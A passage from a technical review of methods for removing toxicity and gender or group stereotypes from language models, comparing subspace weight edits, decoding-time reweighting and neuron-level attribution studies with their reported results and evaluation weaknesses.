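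The edit had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of small models. But DeTox more than halved that model's toxicity, so it must contain toxicity that can be removed. The number of directions is a more likely cause. GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have only 1,024 coordinates, so 1,024 singular vectors span the entire space. With β = 0.1, the edit just multiplies the hidden state by 0.9, which leaves the ranking of candidate next words unchanged. Even in Mistral and GPT-J, which have 4,096 coordinates, the subspace covers a quarter of the dimensions. A comparison with 1,024 random directions would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing toxic ones.

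The researchers also tried applying the edit only when a small classifier predicted from the hidden state that the next token would be toxic. On Mistral, this lowered toxicity to 28.6% with a perplexity of 8.6, better on both measures than editing every token. Spreading weaker edits over layers 15 to 31 gave a toxicity of 32.7% and a perplexity of 8.5.

### Changing only the choice of word

Self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, also finds a toxic region in the model's own representations but never edits a hidden state. It learns a linear boundary between toxic and non-toxic text and uses it to judge each possible next word. If s(w) measures how far the text would lie on the non-toxic side after adding word w, the new probability is

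p′(w) proportional to p(w) × exp(β s(w))

Suppose an insult has a probability of two thirds and s = −1, while a harmless word has a probability of one third and s = +1. With β = 1, the harmless word's probability rises to 79% and the insult's falls to 21%.

Like SASA, the subspace edit of Singh and colleagues only changes the probabilities of the next word, in its case by a factor of exp(−β w · Ph). The subspace edit adjusts a word's probability using the word's output vector and the text so far, while SASA uses the representation of the text with the word included. SASA can therefore treat "garbage" differently in "take out the garbage" and in an insult. It also leaves the hidden states intact, which preserves whatever else they encode but means it can't provide cleaned hidden states for another program to use.

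### What the methods cost at run time

AurA adds no computation after setup, because multiplying a neuron's value by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the corresponding row of the weight matrix and its constant term by the same constant. One can therefore change the weights once and then run the model as usual. A linear map like Linear-AcT's can also be merged into a neighbouring linear layer. The check that a value lies within the toxic range can't be merged, because it depends on the current text, but it takes only a comparison per activation.

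Singh and colleagues measured an increase from 16.5 to 16.9 milliseconds per token on Mistral 7B, and from 7.7 to 8.2 milliseconds on GPT-2 Medium. If the edit applies to every token, multiplying the output vectors by I − βP in advance, where I is the identity matrix, avoids this delay. The version with a classifier still needs the extra computation because whether it applies the edit depends on the token.

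SASA requires the most computation of these methods because the model must compute a representation of the text for every candidate word. Restricting the choice to a few likely words reduces the computation, but if all of those words are toxic, SASA can only pick the least toxic one.

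## Can a toxic subspace be removed from the weights in one edit?

A single edit to the feed-forward weights can remove a few toxic directions from a model, which then runs with no extra computation. GLOSS, the more effective of the two methods in this section, lowered toxicity scores by 38% to 54% on six models of up to 14 billion parameters. It also raised perplexity by 5% to 18%, and nobody has tested what it does to reasoning or knowledge.

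### The 2021 hypothesis

Both methods assume that toxicity occupies only a few of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a model's hidden states. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, tested this on sentence vectors from BERT. Gender has natural word pairs such as "he" and "she", but "idiot" has no inoffensive counterpart, so they created pairs by masking words. For each toxic sentence, they used a classifier to find the word whose removal most lowered the probability of toxicity, masked it, and repeated this until the probability fell below 25%. In "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think", they masked only "idiot".

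They subtracted each masked sentence's vector from the original's, ran principal component analysis on the differences and their negatives, and selected seven components as the toxic subspace. After they projected out that subspace, a classifier recognised 14 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments, down from 867. Removing the subspace found on Wikipedia also worked on comments from a news discussion platform, where the classifier recognised 3 of 1,000.

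But Wang and colleagues had trained the classifier on the original vectors and did not retrain it on the edited ones. After the edit, it labeled almost everything non-toxic, including most of the harmless comments it had wrongly flagged before. An edit that pushes every vector to the same side of the classifier's boundary would have this effect even if toxic and harmless comments were still easy to tell apart. Such a shift occurred in the opposite direction when the researchers removed only the fifth component, and the classifier labeled 1,978 of the 2,000 test comments toxic.

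The study therefore shows that a few directions strongly affect a toxicity classifier, but not that they hold all the information about toxicity. Wang and colleagues left out text generation because it would have made it harder to tell what caused a change. Sudhakar (2021), in *Detoxification of Pretrained Language Models through Subspace Transformation*, reported a common subspace in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models, but also measured success by a classifier's accuracy.

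### How ProFS edits the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, applied the idea to models that generate text. The previous section included results for their method, ProFS ("projection filter for subspaces"), under its earlier name, DeTox. The method has five steps.

1. Take 500 pairs of texts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same opening. The pairs come from the dataset that Lee and colleagues built for DPO.
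2. At each layer to be edited, compute one vector per text. Stack the vectors of the toxic texts as the rows of a matrix X⁺ and those of the non-toxic texts as the rows of X⁻, and subtract:

   T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻

3. Average the rows of X⁻ to get the mean vector μ, and project its direction out of every difference:

   T = T₀ (I − μμᵀ / |μ|²)

4. Compute the singular vectors of T, keep the first k, and build the orthogonal projection onto them:

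   P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ

5. Replace the layer's output weights W with

   W′ = (I − P) W

The columns of W are the value vectors of the layer's neurons, so the last step removes the toxic part of every value vector. Neuron ablation failed because it missed the thousands of neurons that each contribute a little toxicity, but this edit changes those too.

An edited feed-forward layer can no longer write anything along the toxic directions, so the edit also stops its neurons from pushing the hidden state away from toxicity. Attention heads and unedited layers can still write along these directions, so the hidden state may keep some of its toxic part. Projecting the toxic directions out of the hidden state itself would remove that part too, but the model would have to do this for every token.

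### Why the mean direction has to stay

The third step follows from a factor model, which treats each text's vector as a sum of a few components:

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + noise

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + noise

μ represents common words and punctuation, and a⁺ and a⁻ measure how strongly each text uses them. The columns of B are the toxic directions, the columns of C are topic directions, and f and g are the amounts of each in the pair. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the topic but leaves some of μ if a⁺ and a⁻ differ.

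In a toy example with three coordinates, for common words, toxicity and topic, two pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Toxic text | Non-toxic text | Difference | Mean direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 3) | (9, 0, 3) | (−4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (8, 1, −3) | (5, 0, −3) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The first singular vector of the raw differences is about (0.97, −0.23, 0), which is mostly the direction for common words. The mean of the non-toxic texts is (7, 0, 0). Once we remove that direction, the first singular vector is exactly the toxic direction, (0, 1, 0).

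GPT-2 Medium behaves similarly. In layer 14, the words closest to μ are commas, "and" and "the". After centring, the first singular vector promotes swear words and the second promotes "damn", "stupid", "really" and "kinda". The third and fourth promote words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", which relate more to topics than to toxicity. Uppaal and colleagues used cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data, to choose how many directions to remove. They chose two for GPT-2 and ten for the larger models.

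Without the centring step, the edit lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 9.9% but raised its perplexity from 29.7 to 94.9. The edited model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb", so the low toxicity score is little evidence that the edit worked.

The factor model assumes that both texts in a pair share a topic, but this is only roughly true of the real data. In one pair, the non-toxic text describes a new policy of national netball associations, while the "toxic" text reports that they cancelled a tournament and contains no insult. Such imperfect pairs may be why topics appear in the third and fourth singular vectors.

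The choice of layers matters as much as centring. Editing layers 15–24 of GPT-2 Medium lowered toxicity from 48.0% to 26.8%, and editing layers 10–20 lowered it to 32.0%, but editing layers 1–10 raised it to 74.6%. The lower layers handle simpler features of text, so in those layers the main differences between the paired texts may have little to do with toxicity.

### Results compared with DPO and decoding

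The table compares ProFS with 500 pairs to DPO with 2,000. Toxicity is the average classifier score on the 1,199 hardest prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. Capability is the average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning, reading and knowledge. Each cell lists the scores for the unedited model, DPO and ProFS, in that order.

| Model | Toxicity, % | Perplexity | Capability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 48.0 / 36.4 / 26.8 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 32.5 | – |
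| Mistral 7B | 42.5 / 36.4 / 30.4 | 7.5 / 7.5 / 8.0 | 64.2 / 64.6 / 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 33.5 / 24.0 / 26.0 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 8.8 | 63.6 / 63.7 / 63.2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5 / 45.3 / 43.5 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 13.8 | 51.6 / 51.6 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3 / 43.7 / 37.4 | 13.2 / 14.0 / 14.5 | 51.9 / 52.5 / 52.5 |

The averages in the table come from the paper's task-by-task scores. For the two edited versions of Mistral 7B, the paper prints slightly higher averages, 65.3 and 63.6, which do not match those scores.

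ProFS beat DPO on four of the five models, although neither method had much effect on OPT. Average capability fell by at most one point, but Mistral's accuracy on one test, WinoGrande, fell from 74.0% to 71.0%. WinoGrande measures how well a model identifies what a pronoun refers to.

DPO had too little data in this comparison to show its full effect. Lee and colleagues had used DPO with 24,576 pairs to cut the same model's toxicity score by more than half, while ProFS cut it by 44%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that ProFS needs less data than DPO, but not that it can outperform a well-trained DPO model. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO left it at 47.4%. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds on one graphics processor and DPO took 187.

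Uppaal and colleagues also tested DExperts, which combines the model's next-word predictions with those of two additional models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. DExperts lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 13.9%, about half the ProFS score, but its text was less fluent. Perplexity, measured with a larger GPT-2 model, was 26.4 for DExperts, 19.0 for ProFS and 18.5 for the unedited model. DExperts also has to run the additional models for every token.

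In a broader test, the researchers used 500 pairs of preferred and rejected assistant answers instead of toxic and non-toxic text. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, preferred the edited Mistral's answers to the original's 78% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO. The winning answers were not always safe. In one, the edited model responded to a request for help with a fake banking website by saying the task was impossible, then "you can certainly try", and finally "you'll probably succeed, but you'll probably get caught".

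### Why swapping the labels changes nothing

When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs, ProFS still lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0% to 28.2%, while DPO raised it to 51.4%.

Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its difference t. The singular vectors depend only on the sum of t tᵀ over all pairs, and

(−t)(−t)ᵀ = t tᵀ

so they stay the same. In the toy example, swapping the second pair turns (0, 1, 0) into (0, −1, 0), which lies on the same line. The average difference would shrink from 1.5 to 0.5 along the toxic coordinate, so a method based on group means would suffer. The small change in the actual results probably comes from μ, which the researchers compute from the texts labelled non-toxic.

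ProFS therefore finds an axis along which the paired texts differ, but doesn't identify which end is toxic. This doesn't matter for the edit, because a projection removes both ends. Wang and colleagues' method doesn't identify the toxic end either, since they included the negative of every difference.

Uppaal and colleagues present this as an advantage for fuzzy concepts like toxicity, on which annotators often disagree. But the argument covers only pairs in which one text is toxic, the other is not, and their labels have been swapped. It does not help if neither text is toxic, or if the toxic texts also differ from the others in some other consistent way. If they were all more informal, for example, the axis would partly measure informality. The words "really" and "kinda" in GPT-2's second singular vector suggest that this happened to some extent.

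### Is ProFS a cleaner step of DPO?

The title of the paper calls model editing a "denoised variant of DPO". The argument uses a simplified model in which the score of the next word y is w(y) · Wx, where x is a hidden state, W is a weight matrix and w(y) is the word's output vector. With y⁺ and y⁻ as the toxic and non-toxic next words, the first DPO step changes W in proportion to

Σ [ w(y⁻)(x⁻)ᵀ − w(y⁺)(x⁺)ᵀ ], with the sum running over all pairs

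Substituting the factor model for x⁺ and x⁻ splits this step into a term containing the toxic directions B and other terms for common words, topics and noise. The noise averages out with enough pairs. ProFS removes the common-word component and uses singular vectors to isolate B, so it should need fewer pairs.

Uppaal and colleagues derive this formula loosely, by cancelling the terms that come from the softmax denominator. In general, those terms cancel only if x⁺ and x⁻ are equal, and then ProFS would have no difference between hidden states to use.

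They also compared the two methods directly. If G is the change that the first DPO step makes to a layer's weights, the ratio |PG| / |G| measures how much of G lies in the toxic subspace. For GPT-2 Medium, with two toxic directions out of 1,024, a random matrix would give about 0.04. The actual ratio was far higher, especially in later layers and with more preference pairs, but it stayed below 0.5. The two methods therefore overlap, but less than a quarter of the DPO step, measured by squared length, lies in the toxic subspace.

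### How GLOSS builds one subspace for all layers

ProFS computes a separate subspace for each layer. Duan and colleagues object that many layers yield no toxic direction. In GPT-2, the first singular vector promotes swear words in layer 14, but in the first layer it promotes "Painter" and "proper", and in the last layer it promotes "and" and "the". Their method, GLOSS (global toxic subspace suppression), pools the directions from all layers and keeps only those that promote toxic words.

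1. At each layer, find candidate directions as in ProFS, using the outputs of the feed-forward layer for 500 pairs of texts.
2. List the words that each candidate promotes most, and calculate what share of them appears on a list of bad words.
3. Keep the candidates whose share is well above average. The threshold is the mean plus one or two standard deviations, depending on the model.
4. Run principal component analysis on the remaining candidates, and keep enough components to explain 75% to 80% of their variance.
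5. Project these components out of the output weights of every edited feed-forward layer, using the same matrix P each time.

The resulting subspaces have between 5 and 14 dimensions, less than half a percent of the hidden state's dimensions. The two most toxic directions in each model mainly promote swear words and sexual terms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second direction also promotes "male" and "female", and GPT-J has a similar direction. Removing such a direction could weaken the model's encoding of the difference between male and female, but Duan and colleagues did not test this.

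A shared subspace makes sense because all layers add to the same running sum. As evidence, the researchers added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer to the average hidden states of the first and last layers, and found that the resulting vectors were closest to swear words. This test is weak because a word's score for each resulting vector is its score for the hidden state plus 100 times its score for the toxic direction, so a large enough multiple of a swear-word direction will always bring swear words to the top.

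The similarity of the directions themselves is better evidence. The directions from layers 13 and 14 of GPT-2 are almost identical, as are those from layers 20 and 21 of a small Qwen3 model. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that the five most toxic directions in GPT-2 are nearly parallel. The later version also reports toxic directions that differ between layers, so only some directions are shared by all layers.

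### What GLOSS did to six models

Each cell gives the toxicity score on the hardest prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, then the perplexity on Wikipedia text. In Self-Examination, the model checks its own answer, tries again up to three times if it classifies the answer as harmful, and refuses to respond if the retries also fail. This method does not change the weights.

| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS | Self-Examination |
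|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.471 / 11.85 | 0.368 / 12.85 | 0.277 / 14.67 | 0.262 / 14.03 | 0.275 / 11.85 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 / 10.60 | 0.392 / 11.28 | 0.317 / 12.47 | 0.253 / 11.38 | 0.243 / 10.62 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 / 9.67 | 0.292 / 9.92 | 0.227 / 10.75 | 0.214 / 10.14 | 0.242 / 9.66 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 / 13.24 | 0.367 / 13.96 | 0.374 / 14.53 | 0.283 / 14.27 | 0.304 / 13.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 9.71 | 0.275 / 10.71 | 0.296 / 11.59 | 0.245 / 11.16 | 0.248 / 9.71 |
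| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 15.76 | 0.291 / 15.16 | 0.231 / 18.76 | 0.228 / 17.37 | 0.276 / 15.87 |

GLOSS gave lower toxicity and perplexity than ProFS on all six models. It also gave lower toxicity than DPO, but DPO usually raised perplexity less and even lowered it on Gemma. As in the ProFS study, DPO was trained on only 2,000 preference pairs.

The DPO result for GPT-J needs checking. Duan and colleagues report a toxicity score of 0.367, whereas Uppaal and colleagues report 43.7%, both with a perplexity of 13.96. As a result, ProFS beats DPO on this model in one paper but not in the other.

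GLOSS needs more data than ProFS did on GPT-2. With 50 pairs, it lowered the toxicity of Qwen3 8B only to 0.428 and raised perplexity to 13.20, a larger increase than with the full 500 pairs. Going from 500 pairs to 2,000 made almost no difference.

### Does the shared subspace explain the improvement?

Duan and colleagues tested two altered versions of GLOSS. One skips the ranking and uses candidates from all layers, toxic or not. The other removes a random subspace of the same size, perpendicular to the toxic one. These are the results for Qwen3 8B. The second toxicity score comes from about 1,500 English prompts in PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual set.

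| Version of Qwen3 8B | Toxicity, first set | Toxicity, second set | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 |
| Random subspace removed | 0.462 | 0.589 | 13.83 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 |
| GLOSS without ranking | 0.298 | 0.314 | 15.24 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 |

Removing random directions barely changed toxicity on any of the six models, so the reduction depends on which directions GLOSS removes. The perplexity results from this control are harder to explain, because removing eight random directions out of 4,096 should matter very little, yet it raised perplexity more than removing the toxic ones did. In the LEACE experiments, by contrast, removing random directions from LLaMA 7B had no measurable effect on how well it predicted text.

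The ranking step matters more than the shared subspace. Without ranking, GLOSS still uses one subspace for all layers, but it had higher toxicity scores than ProFS on the first prompt set for four of the six models. On Gemma 2 9B, for instance, it scored 0.267 and ProFS 0.231. Much of the advantage over ProFS therefore seems to come from the bad-word list. A version of ProFS that ranked its directions but kept separate subspaces would settle the question, but the paper doesn't test one.

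The two methods also edited different layers in four of the six models. On Qwen3 14B, for example, GLOSS started at layer 16 and ProFS at layer 25. The results are more directly comparable on Llama and Gemma, where both methods edited the same layers. GLOSS lowered toxicity by 0.051 more than ProFS on Llama but by only 0.003 more on Gemma, although its perplexity was lower on both.

Relying on a word list also limits what GLOSS can find. A direction that promotes contempt expressed in polite words would not pass the ranking step. In the final version of the paper, published at ACL in July 2026, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that subtler or culture-specific harm may require a different signal.

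### Could the model just check its own answers?

GLOSS had lower toxicity than Self-Examination in nine of twelve comparisons across six models and two sets of prompts, but several of the differences were tiny. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, GLOSS scored 0.245 and Self-Examination scored 0.248. Self-Examination did slightly better on Qwen3 8B, and it left perplexity almost unchanged on every model.

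Perplexity makes Self-Examination look better than it is, because the check runs after the answer and cannot affect perplexity. Its drawbacks are the time spent on repeated attempts and the answers it withholds. A refusal also counts as non-toxic, so readers would need to know how often it refuses, particularly on harmless prompts. GLOSS always produces an answer and adds no computing time.

Duan and colleagues tested a simpler alternative called Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction to be responsible and avoid harmful content. It lowered toxicity much less, to 0.343 on Qwen3 8B and 0.423 on Qwen3 14B. All the Qwen3 models in the study were base models without assistant training, which may limit how well they follow instructions or judge their own text.

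These results give little reason to edit the weights if an assistant model can be run with a second check. The edit is more useful when extra computing time is a problem, or when someone distributes a model and cannot control how others run it.

### How narrow the capability tests are

Duan and colleagues conclude that GLOSS preserves general capabilities, but the paper and its appendices include no tests of reasoning, knowledge or following instructions. Besides perplexity, they report "fluency" and "consistency". Fluency is the entropy of two- and three-word sequences, which falls when a model repeats itself. It does not detect varied nonsense, which also has high entropy. Consistency measures the overlap in vocabulary between the model's text and a Wikipedia article on the same subject.

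Even these measures show some damage. Consistency fell 22% on Qwen3 14B, from 0.486 to 0.378, and fluency fell from 5.40 to 4.94 on Gemma. ProFS did worse on both measures in these two models. But Uppaal and colleagues tested ProFS on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, so we have better evidence about its effect on capability.

The sample outputs show changes that none of the scores measure. The edited Qwen3 14B completed a prompt that begins "Get your head out of your…" with "your posterior and get to work!", which keeps the rebuke but uses a milder word. The edited Qwen3 8B repeated "I'm not interested in your business" four times and received a toxicity score of 0.012.

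Another prompt begins a news report in which a woman says that a man "shoved his hand" somewhere. The unedited models mostly described a sexual assault. After the edit, several models described a theft instead, with the man reaching into her bag or coat pocket. The toxicity score fell, but a model that avoids the subject would be less useful for writing or summarising reports of real assaults.

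## Can stereotypes be traced to particular layers, heads or neurons?

Most studies find a limited set of components that seem to produce stereotyped predictions, such as "she" after "The nurse said that", but the set differs from study to study. Switching these components off often leaves the measured bias almost unchanged and sometimes raises it. Edits that cover a larger part of the hidden state reduce bias more, but they can also damage accurate predictions about gender. Work on toxicity has had a similar result: toxic value vectors are easy to find in GPT-2, but switching them off changes little.

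### Causal tracing: swapping one component at a time

Causal tracing alters the activity of a single component and measures how the prediction changes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1, more than 90 times as high.

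To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, researchers run the model on both sentences and store the neuron's activation from the sentence about the man. They then rerun the sentence about the nurse with that stored value in place of the neuron's own. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, changing this neuron alone would have doubled it. The opposite test, which changes the word but keeps the neuron at its "nurse" value, measures the effect that bypasses the neuron.

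Vig and colleagues found that relatively few neurons and attention heads carried much of the effect, and that some of them amplified each other. Larger models showed larger effects. But the test compares a stereotyped word with one that is male by definition, so a neuron that passes it may simply encode the link between "man" and "he", which the model needs.

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) searches only the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small because gender information must pass through a head to reach the last word of a prompt, which usually has no gender itself (for example, "that"). But the stereotype could arise earlier, if a feed-forward layer links "nurse" to women at the position of "nurse" before any head copies the result.

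### DAMA: from tracing to a weight edit

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, used causal tracing to decide which weights to edit in Meta's original LLaMA models. Their method, DAMA, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. For a prompt such as "The lifeguard laughed because", they ran the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, they stored the output of every feed-forward layer at every position.
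2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "lifeguard", so that the model could no longer recognise the profession.
3. In the restored runs, they repeated the corrupted run with one feed-forward output at one position set back to its clean value.

If "he" regains its lead over "she" in a restored run, the restored output carries the association. To separate stereotypes from definitions, the researchers fitted a regression similar to the one in the SPLICE experiments:

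P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype + b × definition + c

The two ratings for each profession, one for stereotype and one for definition, come from Bolukbasi and colleagues. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), "lifeguard" scores 0.6 for stereotype and 0 for definition.

In the smallest model, which has 32 layers, two regions stood out: layers 0–5 at the position of the profession, and layers 18–25 at the last position. Limisiewicz and colleagues chose to edit the upper region because it seemed to carry less information about gender that is part of a word's definition. The last layers slightly counteracted the stereotype, and editing the last two made both bias and perplexity worse.

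DAMA edits each chosen layer in four steps.

1. Record what the feed-forward layer adds at the last token of each prompt. This is Wu, where u holds the neurons' activations and W the output weights.
2. For each prompt, use gradient descent to find an output vector that would make "he" likely, one for "she" and one for "they", while keeping predictions for ordinary prompts stable. Subtract the average of the three from each.
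3. Use partial least squares, which looks for directions in one set of vectors that vary together with another set, to relate Wu to these output vectors. Keep the first 256 directions.
4. Project these directions out of the weights, W′ = (I − P) W, and continue with the next layer.

The last step is the same operation that ProFS later used for toxicity. As the paper describes the method, the three vectors for a prompt add up to zero after step 2, and step 3 pairs all three with the same Wu. Their covariance with Wu is therefore exactly zero, so partial least squares cannot identify any directions. The code may centre the vectors differently, but the description does not explain why the 256 directions should represent gender.

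The table gives each score before and after the edit. The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

| Model | Stereotype effect | Definition effect | WinoBias accuracy | WinoBias gap | StereoSet, gender | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 / −0.005 | 0.320 / 0.038 | 59.1 / 57.3 | 40.3 / 31.5 | 71.9 / 69.3 | 26.1 / 28.9 | 69.1 / 68.3 |
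| 13B | 0.270 / 0.148 | 0.351 / 0.222 | 70.5 / 66.4 | 35.7 / 31.1 | 71.4 / 68.6 | 19.8 / 21.0 | 70.6 / 70.3 |
| 30B | 0.265 / 0.105 | 0.343 / 0.172 | 71.0 / 63.7 | 36.0 / 26.7 | 68.4 / 65.7 | 20.5 / 19.6 | 72.9 / 71.6 |
| 65B | 0.249 / 0.185 | 0.316 / 0.251 | 73.3 / 71.1 | 35.7 / 27.2 | 69.5 / 67.1 | 19.5 / 20.1 | 73.9 / 67.7 |

On the 7B model, DAMA removed the effect of stereotypes on pronoun predictions, but it also removed 88% of the effect of words that are gendered by definition, such as "boy". The probability of "he" after "The boy stayed up because" fell from 54% to 9%. Limisiewicz and colleagues had tried to prevent this by leaving such words out of the training prompts. In the larger models, the two effects shrank by similar proportions, so the edit weakened the effect of gender in general more than it targeted stereotypes.

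In the 13B and 30B models, the WinoBias gap narrowed only because they got worse at stereotypical sentences, the easier half of the test. The two halves are equally large, so the accuracy on each can be calculated. In the 30B model, it fell from 89% to 77% on stereotypical sentences and from 53% to 50% on those that contradict a stereotype. The 7B and 65B models did improve on the latter, by two to three points.

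StereoSet scores fell by less than three points in every model. Fine-tuning the 7B model lowered its score more, to 62.9, but nearly doubled perplexity to 51.1. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe performance on ordinary tasks as almost unaffected, which fits the smaller models, but the 65B model lost six points on ARC-Easy. In that model, DAMA removed 2,048 of 8,192 dimensions from each edited layer, far more than the 5 to 14 dimensions GLOSS removes for toxicity.

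### Integrated gradients: adding up small changes

Integrated gradients gives each neuron a score for its contribution to a prediction. If the neuron's activation is a, one raises it from 0 to a in small steps, measures at each step how steeply the prediction changes, and computes

score = a × average slope between 0 and a

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2. The probability of "she" rises from 50% to 70% as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 70%. The slope at the actual activation is zero, which would suggest that the neuron has no influence. But the average slope between 0 and 2 is 10 points per unit, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives a score of 20 points.

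If only one neuron varies, its attribution score equals the change from switching it off. Attribution and ablation should therefore agree for a single neuron on a single prompt. They can disagree when researchers switch off many neurons together or test the edit on different text from what they used to find the neurons.

### Four searches in 2026

Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, report the most concentrated stereotypes. They studied BERT, which fills in missing words rather than predicting the next one. They extracted 1,018 stereotypes from CrowS-Pairs and had GPT-4o mini write ten sentences for each with the group left blank, such as "… are often accused of lacking work ethic" for young people. Using integrated gradients, they identified an average of only 1.3 to 2.5 feed-forward neurons per stereotype, although this number depends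 on the cutoff.

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026), by contrast, found candidate neurons in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small. D'Souza compared each neuron's activation on a stereotyped word with its activation on the opposite word and on an unrelated one, such as "dirty", "clean" and "paper" after "The Hispanic is usually". Of the 200 feed-forward outputs with the highest ratios, 33 were in layer 4 and at least 8 were in every other layer. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, which suggests division by an activation close to zero, so they are weak evidence that a neuron is specialised.

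D'Souza also trained a classifier to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using attention head outputs. It reached 73% accuracy for GPT-2 small and 80% for Llama 3.2 1B, and removing the most useful 5% of the outputs reduced accuracy to chance. But a classifier given only GPT-2's stored word vectors also reached 73%. The first classifier may therefore detect words like "dirty" without using any association that the model computes between the word and a group.

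In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) found the strongest bias signal in the last layer. They tested Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Salamandra-2B, which had substantial training in Spanish, using pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job". These models use the newer, gated type of feed-forward layer, in which each activation is the product of two values. They scored each neuron's bias by the average size of the difference in its activation between paired prompts.

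The last layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and kind of bias. However, the researchers compared raw activations, so a layer with larger activations would score higher for any difference between prompts. Testing pairs of prompts that differ in an unrelated word, such as "table" and "chair", would show how much of the pattern is specific to words about people. The score also doesn't distinguish neurons that promote a stereotype from neurons that only encode the group.

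In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at the final hidden state, whose coordinates they call neurons. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. To find words that provoke stereotypes, they put candidate words into templates such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" and kept the ones for which the model's guesses were most lopsided. They then computed integrated gradients in two directions. The forward version measures how much each coordinate contributes to a confident guess about the group. The backward version starts from the group and measures how much each coordinate contributes to differences in the words the model picks.

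Studies have not traced stereotypes to one location. DAMA's tracing suggests that the last layers counteract gender stereotypes, whereas Fairness Pruning finds its strongest signal there. Both findings can be true, because a neuron that suppresses a stereotype also responds differently to different groups. Lin and colleagues tried their edit on the first layer of Llama 3.2, where the attribution scores were 4 to 1,300 times smaller than in the last layer. The edit still lowered the StereoSet score in seven of eight tests, and in two of them it worked better than editing the last layer. A low attribution score is therefore poor evidence that a layer does not contribute to stereotyping.

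### Does switching off the candidates reduce bias?

The table lists one or two main edits from each study. BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about two people. In its ambiguous questions, the text lacks the information needed to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype, so zero is neutral.

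| Study and model | Edit | Bias before and after | Ability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Souza, GPT-2 small | about 400 attention outputs set to zero | StereoSet 55.97 → 55.85 | language score 90.78 → 90.66 |
| D'Souza, Llama 3.2 1B | most useful attention outputs set to zero | StereoSet 58.22 → 57.68 | language score 91.14 → 90.97 |
| Martra and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 5 neurons set to zero | BBQ religion 5.33 → 3.67 | 98–101% of original scores on five tests |
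| Martra and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 40 neurons set to zero | BBQ religion 5.33 → 6.67 | not tested |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, forward | 10% of final coordinates set to a constant | StereoSet gender 77.3 → 68.8 | language score 100 → 100 |
| Voria and colleagues, BERT base (uncased) | about 15 neurons set to zero | perplexity on stereotypes × 2.34 | perplexity on control prompts × 2.03 |

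D'Souza's ablation experiments did not confirm the results of the search. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked neurons of each type, one at a time, changed the likelihood of the stereotyped word by 0.03% or less on average, and 41% to 51% of the ablations made that word more likely. Switching off about 400 attention outputs together also had almost no effect. GPT-2's score on StereoSet items with a missing word rose slightly, from 61.68 to 61.78. D'Souza's explanation, which also fits toxic neurons, is that many components support the same direction, so the rest still carry the stereotype when some are removed.

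The small edits in Fairness Pruning had larger effects, but they did not consistently reduce bias. Switching off 5 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B lowered the religion score on ambiguous questions but raised it from 3.74 to 4.63 on questions where the text gives the answer. Switching off 40 made both scores worse than in the unedited model. In the 3B model, switching off 5 neurons made both scores slightly worse, while switching off 20 lowered the ambiguous score from 6.00 to 1.50 and moved the other past zero, from 3.84 to −1.67.

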